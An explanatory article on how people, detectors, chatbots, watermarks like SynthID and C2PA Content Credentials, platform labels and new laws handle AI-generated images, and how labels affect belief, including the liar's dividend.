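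*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found much higher accuracy. Its 1,664 participants averaged 85.2% on a mix of real portraits and portraits generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were generated, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Portraits were also the easiest subject in the Microsoft quiz.

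The choice of images can therefore change the result as much as the age of the model. Someone who wants to deceive can generate fifty pictures and post the most convincing one, so results for hand-picked images are probably a better guide to deliberate fakes than results for typical images.

Accuracy also varies between people. In Kim and Kim's study, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among phone users, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among computer users, it fell by about 9 points over the same range. Participants used their own devices, so screen size may not explain the difference. Being good at recognising real faces helps only a little. In a study described in PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, were right 57% of the time, about 7% better than other motivated participants.

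### Whether training helps

Training can help people spot generated images but also make them more suspicious of real photographs. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real faces by 5.

In one study, an expert spent 30 minutes showing 32 American intelligence analysts the typical faults of generated images, such as impossible hands, waxy skin, garbled text and inconsistent shadows. The expert also showed them real photographs with compression and focus faults, so that they wouldn't treat every flaw as a sign of AI. Each analyst judged 40 images before the session and 40 after. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets wouldn't be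 mistaken for an effect of training.

After the training, overall accuracy rose by 9 points, from 72%. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 points, though the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7. The 4-point gain on generated images could be due to chance. Accuracy on portraits improved by about 40 points, but no other kind of picture showed a clear change. The training may therefore not help much with other pictures, such as one of a bombed ward.

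A trial with a control group had a weaker result. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, trained participants improved from 67.4% to 71.1%, while untrained ones went from 68.1% to 68.3%. The difference between the groups after training wasn't statistically significant.

Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes an Australian National University study in which 45 people completed six blocks of 96 tasks. In each task, they learned whether a face was real and rated a quality such as its symmetry, attractiveness or expressiveness. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, which is possible only if it started at about 50% or below. The fakes came from StyleGAN, an older generator, and people often do worse than chance on its faces. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection*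 (2025), people with typical abilities recognised 31% of such faces in another study, and brief training raised this only to 51%.

The Australian researchers trained people to judge faces by overall impression because visible faults disappear as generators improve. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical and less memorable than real ones, but a user can ask a newer model for an asymmetrical or unusual face. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* says the researchers still need to find out whether the training works for other generators.

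### What detectors learn

Developers train a detector on large collections of photographs and generated images. The detector gives each new image a score between 0 and 1, and usually flags those that score at least 0.5 as generated. The clues it uses depend on its design.

Some detectors look for a faint, regular pattern that an image model can leave when it expands its compressed version of a picture into pixels. The pattern is invisible to the eye but shows up when software separates the image into frequencies, much as it might separate a sound into high and low notes. Other detectors examine noise, the tiny irregularities that a camera's sensor leaves across the whole picture. A generated image has none of these or has different ones.

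A third approach measures reconstruction error. The detector passes a picture through part of an image generator, which compresses and rebuilds it, and compares the result with the original. Generators usually rebuild generated images more accurately than photographs, so a small difference suggests a fake. Finally, a detector can use embeddings from a large vision model such as CLIP. These capture broader features, including lighting and composition, so the detector relies less on the traces of one generator.

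All of these clues can fail on a new generator. Detectors can also learn the wrong clue in training. If all the photographs are compressed files and the generated images are not, the detector may learn to recognise compression. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a detector called PGC did worse than chance on pictures of textures, flagging 80.6% of the real ones as generated but only 38.9% of those from GPT Image 2.

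Compression and resizing remove fine detail, which contains many of the clues. Copying can also add false clues. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested detectors on original files, on copies sent through online platforms, and on copies that had been digitised again, for example from a screen. For one detector, GramNet, digitising images again barely changed accuracy on generated images but cut accuracy on photographs from 74.7% to 62.0%, so the main effect was that more photographs were wrongly labelled as generated.

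Partly edited photographs are even harder to detect, because most of their pixels came from a camera. The detector tested in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) did better on fully generated images than on edited ones. In one case in China, someone submitted a picture of a shopfront as proof that a fire hazard was gone. An editing tool had removed two parked vehicles and left the rest almost unchanged. Of 24 detectors and chatbots tested on the original photograph and the edited one, none both accepted the original and flagged the edit.

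### From the laboratory to the web

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims about news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People checked the label of every generated image against a creator's disclosure, an original photograph, a visible mark or a published investigation. The researchers didn't use detectors to choose the images, a method that would have favoured fakes that detectors can catch.

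Detectors are usually far more accurate in laboratory tests than on images gathered from the web. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports 97.4% accuracy for a new detector on a standard collection. On web images, most of the older methods tested were around 60% accurate, and a few exceeded 80%.

Scores fell further on Yu and colleagues' collection. They use balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%:

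balanced accuracy = (recall + share of photographs correctly accepted) / 2

The earlier benchmarks in the table are eight other collections, four of them gathered mainly from the web.

| Tool | Average on earlier benchmarks | Yu and colleagues' collection | Generated images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 (detector) | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID (detector) | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
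| B-Free (detector) | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| FakeVLM (specialist AI judge) | 72.2% | 58.5% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (chatbot) | Not tested | 69.4% | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (chatbot) | Not tested | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

PE-518 had the best average on the earlier benchmarks but missed more than three-quarters of the circulating fakes. Lowering the score at which it flags an image would catch more of them but also cause many more false alarms, because all ten conventional detectors also became worse at ranking fakes above real photographs.

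The collection isn't a random sample of fakes, because it leaves out any that nobody has exposed, and these may be the most convincing. Crude fakes that fool nobody may also be missing because they never attract a fact-checker, so typical generated images could be easier to detect than the ones in the collection.

### Whether chatbots do better

General-purpose chatbots that accept images did better than conventional detectors on this collection. The eight chatbots that Yu and colleagues tested caught 52% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 6% of the photographs. The ten conventional detectors caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs.

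Part of the chatbots' advantage comes from world knowledge. In a test by Yu and colleagues, Kimi K3 classified a generated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake. Its explanation cited the sign's survival of the wildfire, along with irregular letters and flames. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same picture as real because of its plausible lighting and terrain.

Chatbots also rely on text around the picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 fakes both as originally posted and cropped to the image. Cropping lowered the chatbots' recall by 12.8 points but raised the conventional detectors' recall by 5. On the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the supposed event, the chatbots' recall fell by 45 points. Captions are legitimate evidence, but anyone who reposts a fake can crop them out. The chatbots may also have seen some of these well-known fakes during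 training, which wouldn't help them detect new ones.

Chatbots vary widely in how well they tell generated faces from photographs. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-4o classified 28 of 48 images correctly and GPT-5.2 classified 45. But on average, the six models tested detected only 50.4% of the faces made by Gemini 3, so a chatbot that does well on one generator's faces may do badly on another's.

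Using a chatbot and a conventional detector together can catch some of the fakes that one of them misses. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten conventional detectors missed, and B-Free caught 79 that Gemini missed. But flagging an image whenever either tool does also combines their false alarms. Only 35 of the 80 possible pairs of a chatbot and a conventional detector had a higher balanced accuracy than the chatbot alone.

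### When most of the images are real

When generated images are rare, most of a good detector's flags can be false alarms, as with graders of toxic images. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are generated, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the photographs. It will flag 45 generated images (0.90 × 50) and about 48 photographs (0.05 × 950), so slightly less than half of its flags are correct.

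If 500 of the 1,000 images are generated, the same detector flags 450 generated images and 25 photographs, and a flag is right 95% of the time. In general, if *p* is the share of images that are generated:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate)

The table applies this formula to the rates Yu and colleagues measured and to the average viewer in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*.

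| Who or what checks the images | Flags that are right if 5% are generated | Flags that are right if 50% are generated |
|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 49% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 97% |
| B-Free | 38% | 92% |
| FakeVLM | 7% | 57% |
| Average viewer | 13% | 75% |

A social network that scans every upload may be closer to the first column, or worse off if generated images are even rarer there. Automatic labels from such a detector would mark many real photographs as AI-generated, which would help anyone who wanted to dismiss those photographs. A fact-checker who receives only suspicious pictures may be closer to the second column, and can give a flag much more weight.

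If half the images are generated, 40% of those that B-Free doesn't flag are still fakes. A clean result would therefore reduce the editor's doubt about a picture only slightly, from 50% to 40%.

Detectors can make the same mistakes as each other, as AI judges do, so agreement from a second detector is weaker evidence than it seems. In Yu and colleagues' test, at least three-quarters of the tools in every group missed the same 96 fakes.

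### The order in which verifiers check

Professional verifiers usually start with the source, then look for earlier copies, then check the place and time, and examine the pixels last. The earlier checks can produce evidence that another person can confirm, whereas a detector gives only a probability.

For the picture of the bombed ward, the editor would first find out who posted it and ask for the original file and any pictures taken just before and after. A photographer who was there can usually supply these and describe the scene. Signed metadata, if it has survived, may show where the file came from. If the person who made the picture admits to generating it and can show how, the question is settled. An anonymous account that doesn't reply proves nothing, since witnesses in a war have good reasons to stay anonymous.

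A reverse image search can then find earlier copies. If the picture appeared online two years before the alleged attack, the claim is false even if the photograph is genuine. A detector can't catch this, because the photograph is real. A search may also find the original of an edited photograph, which shows what changed, as it did with the missing vehicles. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because a new photograph and a new fake both have none. The editor should also search for the image itself instead of reading more posts about the attack. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which searching online to check false stories made people more likely to believe them.

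To check the place and time, the editor can compare the windows, signs and surrounding buildings with maps, satellite images and other photographs, and check whether the weather and shadows fit the stated date. People nearby can say whether an attack happened. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted a generated picture of severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. The inspection showed whether the bridge was safe without anyone having to analyse the picture.

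Checking the place and time can show that a picture isn't what its caption claims, but it can't prove that the picture is a photograph, because people also generate images of real events. Yu and colleagues' collection includes 20 such images, paired with photographs of the same events.

The editor examines the image itself only after these steps. A garbled hospital sign or an impossible reflection is good reason for suspicion, though compression can also distort small text. A detector's flag justifies further investigation, but the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that the photograph is authentic, especially if someone may have edited only part of it. If doubts remain, the editor can still report the bombing using other evidence and leave the picture out.

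## Marking generated images at the source

A company that generates a picture knows where it came from, so it can save the newspaper editor much of this work by marking the picture when it is made. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, distinguishes marking, which puts a signal in the content for software to find, from disclosure, which is a visible notice for people. OpenAI uses two such marks, a watermark and signed metadata known as Content Credentials. Both help establish an image's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was changed.

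### Signed metadata

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When ChatGPT generates a picture, for example of a bombed hospital ward, OpenAI's software writes a manifest, a short record of which tool made the file and when. It adds a cryptographic hash of the image to the manifest, which only an exact copy of the image will match. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only OpenAI should have, and attaches a certificate linking the key to the company.

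To check the file, the editor's software recalculates its hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also verifies the signature with OpenAI's public key and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. The hashes won't match if someone has repainted part of the ward, and the signature check will fail if someone has changed the date in the manifest.

Honest edits also change the hash, so the standard allows for a chain of manifests. If a designer crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program writes a second manifest that lists the change, refers to the first manifest and contains a new hash, and signs it with its own key. The editor can follow the chain back to ChatGPT. If the designer uses a program that doesn't support the standard, the record may disappear or no longer match the picture.

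A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this statement about this file and that neither has changed since, but not that the picture is true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and someone can publish a signed photograph of a hospital ward with a caption that names the wrong war. OpenAI warns in *Provenance signals in content processed by OpenAI tools* that its marks don't guarantee that content is accurate, unedited or in the right context. The marks also contain no details of the user or the prompt, so they can't show who made the picture or why.

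A mark from an AI company doesn't prove that the scene is invented. If a photographer asks ChatGPT to brighten a real photograph of a bombed ward, the new file may carry the same marks as a picture generated from scratch. OpenAI says a mark alone doesn't show whether, or how far, its tools generated or edited the content. A complete chain of manifests could settle the question, but only if the camera signed the original and every later program kept the record.

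### A signal in the pixels

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, relies on two neural networks. According to Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, an encoder takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical one with the signal in it, and a decoder examines an image and returns a score for how likely it is to contain the signal. The developers train them on marked and unmarked images, many of which they have compressed, cropped or recoloured. Training rewards the pair when the decoder tells the two groups apart, on one condition:

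visible difference between the original and the marked image ≤ a fixed limit

Raising the limit makes the signal easier to find after edits but also easier to see. DeepMind's team tested visibility by looking at pairs of images and trying to pick the marked one. They wanted the mark to be so hard to see that they would be right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use one watermark for all its image generators and offer it to other companies. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

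The decoder's score becomes a verdict only when the developers choose a threshold. One way is to compare the score with those of images known to have no watermark:

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (number of unmarked images + 1)

If four of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the editor's picture, *p* is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If the software reports a watermark only when *p* is 0.001 or less, it should wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked image in a thousand, provided the comparison images resemble those people upload. The software can also compare the picture with marked images, and give no verdict when its score doesn't clearly fit either group.

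A watermark can also contain a short message, called a payload, that identifies the company or model behind the image. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits. After common edits, the decoder reads 99.59% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would recover the whole message from only 57% of images (0.9959¹³⁶). The real figure should be higher because errors probably cluster in the most damaged images. Developers can also protect the message by repeating information within it, but this leaves less room for other information, and a manifest can hold far more.

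Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O against other companies' watermarks on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as rotation, compression and added text, and set each system to wrongly flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked images under the strongest edits.

| Watermark | Developer | Found after edits of random strength | Found after the strongest edits |
|---|---|---|---|
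| SynthID-O | Google | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| WAM | Meta | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | Meta | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| TrustMark-Q | Adobe | 78.8% | 68.8% |
| InvisMark | Microsoft | 70.2% | 60.3% |

Google developed SynthID, which won the test, and also chose the edits. It trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of such edits, while the developers of the other watermarks may not have prepared for some of them. VideoSeal is also designed mainly for video. The test is still good evidence that a watermark can survive ordinary handling, but it doesn't show how well SynthID resists deliberate attempts to remove it.

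SynthID-O's low false alarm rate gives it a large advantage over detectors that work without marks. If 5% of images carried the watermark, about 98% of its flags would be right at these rates, compared with 49% for the detector in the earlier example. But if only one image in a thousand carried it, half the flags would be wrong. A social network that scans every upload therefore needs a false alarm rate well below 0.1%.

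Anyone can write software that checks Content Credentials, because the standard and the keys for checking signatures are public. Companies usually keep a watermark's decoder to themselves and offer checks as a service, since open access to the decoder would help attackers. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reports that anyone can upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. OpenAI has a public page for checking its own images. Although both companies use SynthID, each company's checker covers only its own output, so an editor has to try them in turn.

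### Using the two together

Content Credentials are easy to lose because they are stored in a file's metadata. A screenshot doesn't copy this metadata, and converting or uploading the file can remove it. A watermark often survives these changes because it is part of the picture. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding SynthID watermarks in May 2026 to images that already had Content Credentials.

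The two checks can disagree. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows a sample result in which the software finds a trusted OpenAI signature, with the time of generation to the second, but no SynthID watermark. Here is how an editor could interpret each combination:

| Credentials | Watermark | What the editor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Found | An OpenAI tool processed the image, and nobody has changed the file since OpenAI signed it. |
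| Valid | Not found | The same. OpenAI may have made the image before it adopted SynthID, or the signal may be too weak to detect. |
| Missing | Found | An OpenAI tool probably processed the image. The manifest's details are gone, and someone may have edited the picture since. |
| Missing | Not found | The check doesn't show where the image came from. |

People can deliberately remove or forge watermarks. Removing one helps a fake pass as a photograph, and forging one could discredit a genuine photograph because a checker would link it to an AI company. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they aim to make attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

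DeepMind makes each watermark depend on the picture it marks, so that people can't simply transfer it to another. A company can add a check by storing embeddings of the images it generates. If a picture has the right watermark but matches nothing in the database, the mark may be a forgery. However, storage costs money and false matches become more common as the database grows, so the company may have to delete old entries. DeepMind can update the decoder at any time, but fixing a weakness in the encoder doesn't change the watermark in pictures that people have already downloaded.

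### Who marks their images

OpenAI started adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. For Images 2.5, it uses both marks in ChatGPT and its API. Coverage has gaps for older models that OpenAI plans to retire, including GPT Image 1.5, and varies when customers use its models through Microsoft's cloud service.

Google adds its SynthID watermark to all its AI-generated images, and Gemini can check for both SynthID and Content Credentials. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal. Adobe helped lead development of the C2PA standard, which some camera makers and news organisations use to sign their work and show where it came from. A camera's signature gives an editor evidence that a file came from that camera, which is more useful than finding no sign of AI.

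People who run an open model on their own computers don't have to mark their images. Adding a SynthID watermark and signing a manifest are separate steps after generation, so whoever controls the software decides whether to include them. Someone who wants to deceive an editor can choose a generator that adds no marks.

### Whether platforms show the marks

A mark helps most people only if the site where they see the picture detects it and labels the picture. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tools.

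Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share labelled as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Instagram's result is too low for sampling error to explain, since the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. These were also easy cases, because the files came straight from major companies' tools and nobody had tried to hide their origin.

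Some failures came from companies recording the same fact in different places. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says Meta AI used an older metadata field to record that an image was generated. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Indicator also found that the result depended on the device used to upload the image. In the first audit, Andy Parsons of Adobe said many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

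The audits counted visible labels, so they don't show how often a platform deleted the mark and how often it kept the mark but showed no label. An auditor can find out which happened by downloading the posted copy and checking it for both marks. If the marks survived, the editor can still check a downloaded picture.

Where labels appear, they vary in detail. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes LinkedIn's "CR" badge, which opens to show the software or camera, the date and the organisation that issued the credentials. Meta's "AI info" label leads to an explanation of whether AI created the content or only modified it.

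On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI-generated content on Instagram and Facebook. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that repeat offenders' accounts will no longer be recommended to new users. Creators can restore a post's reach by disclosing the AI content or asking for a review. The policy depends on Meta finding undisclosed images, which Instagram did badly in March, even with images from well-known tools.

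The companies' own checkers also have gaps. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies whose tools generate images, video or audio. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detection tool. Only one of the other companies' tools recognised every image made by that company's AI. The EBU also cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta said the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

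### What the law requires

Marking was largely voluntary in Europe and the United States until August 2026. These are the main duties now:

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duty for images | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative systems | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations and professionals that use such systems | Visibly disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
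| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with at least a million users a month | Offer a public detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in each image | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Providers and online platforms | Label generated content visibly and in its metadata | 1 September 2025 |

The later European date comes from the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which took effect on 27 July. Under Article 111 of the Act, the extra four months apply only to systems on the market before 2 August. A company that launched an image generator in September had to mark its output from the first day. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

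For generated pictures, the EU requires a visible label only on deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. People who make pictures for personal, non-professional use are exempt. DLA Piper adds that content that defies the laws of physics is also exempt, because a reasonable viewer wouldn't think it could exist. A health service that publishes a realistic generated picture of a doctor may therefore have to label it, but a picture of a doctor with wings would probably be exempt.

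Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the code adds no duties beyond the Act, but companies that don't sign it have to show national authorities that their own methods are adequate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that when no single technique is good enough, providers need at least two layers of marking. For images, these are normally signed, time-stamped metadata and a watermark. According to the IPTC (2026), C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

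Signatories must also preserve existing metadata marks, where technically possible, when their systems edit a picture, and forbid users from deliberately removing them. They must provide a detection tool, generally free of charge, with unlimited free access for groups that include journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark checks work together, which they could do through a shared detection service or a public signal in each image that shows which company's checker to use. The editor would then not have to try every checker in turn.

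The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November 2026. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes the open FLUX models. Adobe, Midjourney, Alibaba, ByteDance and SpaceX, which owns Grok, had not signed. Companies can comply with the law without signing, so their absence doesn't show that they break it. The final code softened an earlier draft's requirements for model-level marking, which would have mattered most for models that people download.

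Indicator judged that the seven companies without a public detection tool seemed to be breaking current California law. An amendment signed in October 2025 extends the state's rules to large online platforms, which must tell users about the provenance data they find in content, starting on 1 January 2027. The amendment also covers makers of cameras and phones from 2028.

China's measures already require platforms to check uploaded files for metadata marks. A platform must label a post as generated if it finds a mark, as possibly generated if only the user says so, and as suspected of being generated if it detects other traces of AI. The measures also prohibit people from maliciously removing or forging labels. The graded labels let a platform warn viewers without giving a guess from the pixels the same weight as a signed record.

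### When a check finds nothing

A picture without marks may be a photograph, since many cameras don't sign their files. It may also come from an open model or from a company whose checker the editor hasn't tried, or have been made before its developer added marks. It may also have lost its marks when it was copied. OpenAI's tool therefore doesn't give a definite answer when it finds neither mark.

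The more often generated images still have a mark, the more a missing one should reassure the editor. Suppose half the suspicious pictures that reach the newspaper are generated and the rest are photographs. If 60% of the generated pictures come from tools that add a mark the editor can check, and the mark survives in 80% of those, the check will find a mark in 48% of the generated pictures. Of every 200 suspicious pictures, 52 generated ones and 100 photographs will then have no mark, so an unmarked picture still has a 34% chance of being generated.

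That figure assumes that people choose a generator without considering whether it adds a watermark. If everyone who sends the newspaper a fake deliberately uses one that doesn't, the chance stays at 50% however well the watermark works. The editor still has to ask who took the picture, find the earliest copy and confirm that the hospital was bombed.

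## How labels and known fakes change what people believe

Suppose a platform finds a watermark in a picture of a bombed hospital ward and labels it "AI-generated". Viewers may conclude that nobody bombed the hospital, although the picture could illustrate a real attack. A useful label would make people doubt false posts without making them doubt true ones.

### Labels on false images

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner below the image. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

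Every label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 moves a typical viewer from the middle of the group to about the 40th percentile, so labels make people only somewhat more doubtful. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from the published averages.

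| Label | Change in belief, October 2023 | Change in belief, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 | about −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | Not tested |
| "False" | −0.23 | Not tested |
| "Altered" | Not tested | about −0.17 |
| "Misleading" | Not tested | about −0.21 |
| "Misleading" and "altered" | Not tested | −0.28 |
| "Misleading" and "AI-generated" | Not tested | −0.34 |

In October, "manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did. In December, "AI-generated" worked about as well as "misleading", which gives less reason to prefer harsher words. Combining those two labels had the largest effect, but it was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

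The label's wording made more difference to what people said they would do. "AI-generated" had no significant effect on their willingness to share, like or comment on a post in either experiment. In the October experiment, the other labels all reduced willingness to share and like, but the effects in December were smaller and many were not statistically significant. These answers are only stated intentions. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the banner at first, and people scrolling through a real feed would probably miss it more often.

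A more detailed label may help people understand what they are looking at. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people found more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy. The extra detail didn't reduce their engagement, though a study of that size could miss a small reduction.

### Labels on true posts

All the posts Wittenberg and colleagues used were misleading, so a participant who disbelieved everything would have seemed well informed. Researchers need to include true posts to find out whether labels improve people's judgement.

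*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested labels on AI-generated images in two experiments, in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. The labels made the images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less likely to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

A survey of 1,354 Americans and Europeans in April 2025 found a similar problem. Each person saw 24 posts that paired a true or false claim with a photograph or a generated image. When a false claim came with a generated image, people rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But people in the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with generated images and more likely to believe false claims with photographs, apparently because they treated the labels as a guide to whether the claims were true.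 Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, though the difference was barely significant.

*It Works When It Works* reports the opposite result from experiments on political images. Labels changed people's views of how an image was made, but not whether they thought it was true or would engage with it. The labels were equally convincing on images that weren't AI-generated, so people are likely to believe a label that a platform wrongly puts on a photograph. Because the experiments disagree about true posts, a platform should test its own label on true and false posts before using it widely.

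Experiments on text are a poor guide to images. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, surveyed 1,601 Americans about policy messages. Most people believed the labels naming each message's author, but the labels didn't make the messages less persuasive. This makes sense because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while a picture of a bombed ward is evidence of an attack only if a camera recorded it. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made scientific misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. If the same is true of images, a label on the English health service's vaccination posters could reduce trust in sound advice.

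### Images without a label

When some images have labels, viewers may assume that the rest are genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Everyone saw twelve posts, six with news photographs and six with generated or altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had labels. Participants rated how sure they were that each event had happened.

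On a scale from 0 to 100, labels lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 9 points, or 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by about 2 points, or 0.06 standard deviations. Some of this extra trust was deserved because it went to photographs, whose ratings rose by 2.4 points. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 1.1 points. Only the increase for photographs was statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish that the two increases differed.

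Other results on unlabelled images are mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found that seeing labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, so there was almost no overall effect.

Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on how many fakes the platform catches. Suppose each labelled fake loses 9.1 points of belief and each unlabelled one gains 1.9, the average rise for all unlabelled images. The platform then has to label at least 17% of the fakes to reduce belief in them overall:

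1.9 / (9.1 + 1.9) = 0.17

Instagram labelled 14% of the generated posts in Indicator's March 2026 audit. By this estimate, its labels would have slightly increased total belief in fakes. The real effect may be better, because the experiment labelled half of the AI images, and viewers who rarely see labels may infer less from a missing one.

### The liar's dividend

Public awareness of fakes can also help people who want to deny something real. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this the liar's dividend. Their argument has several premises:

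- People learn that software can produce convincing fakes.
- They therefore become readier to doubt genuine recordings.
- Someone caught on a genuine recording can exploit that doubt by calling it fake.
- Supporters who don't want to believe the recording have a convenient excuse to reject it.

Chesney and Citron conclude that the liar's dividend, the benefit liars gain by dismissing real evidence as fake, grows as the public learns more about fakes. They also expected false denials to be hard to disprove quickly, because no reliable detection method existed.

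Political scientists tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal over a politician's offensive remark. They then saw either no response or a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

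Among people who had read about the scandal, the two versions raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

The results were weaker when people had watched the scandal on video. In February 2021, calling the video a deepfake made no significant difference. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but stressing uncertainty still didn't raise support. By then, more people had heard of deepfakes, which fits Chesney and Citron's argument. But the second experiment also came just after an election, when voters may have been more willing to defend their own side.

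The politicians may not have benefited from awareness of fakes in particular. One of the experiments compared calling a story fake news with an ordinary denial and with an apology. Calling it fake news did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over the ordinary denial was 0.06 and could be due to chance. Much of the dividend may therefore be the benefit politicians have always gained from denying things.

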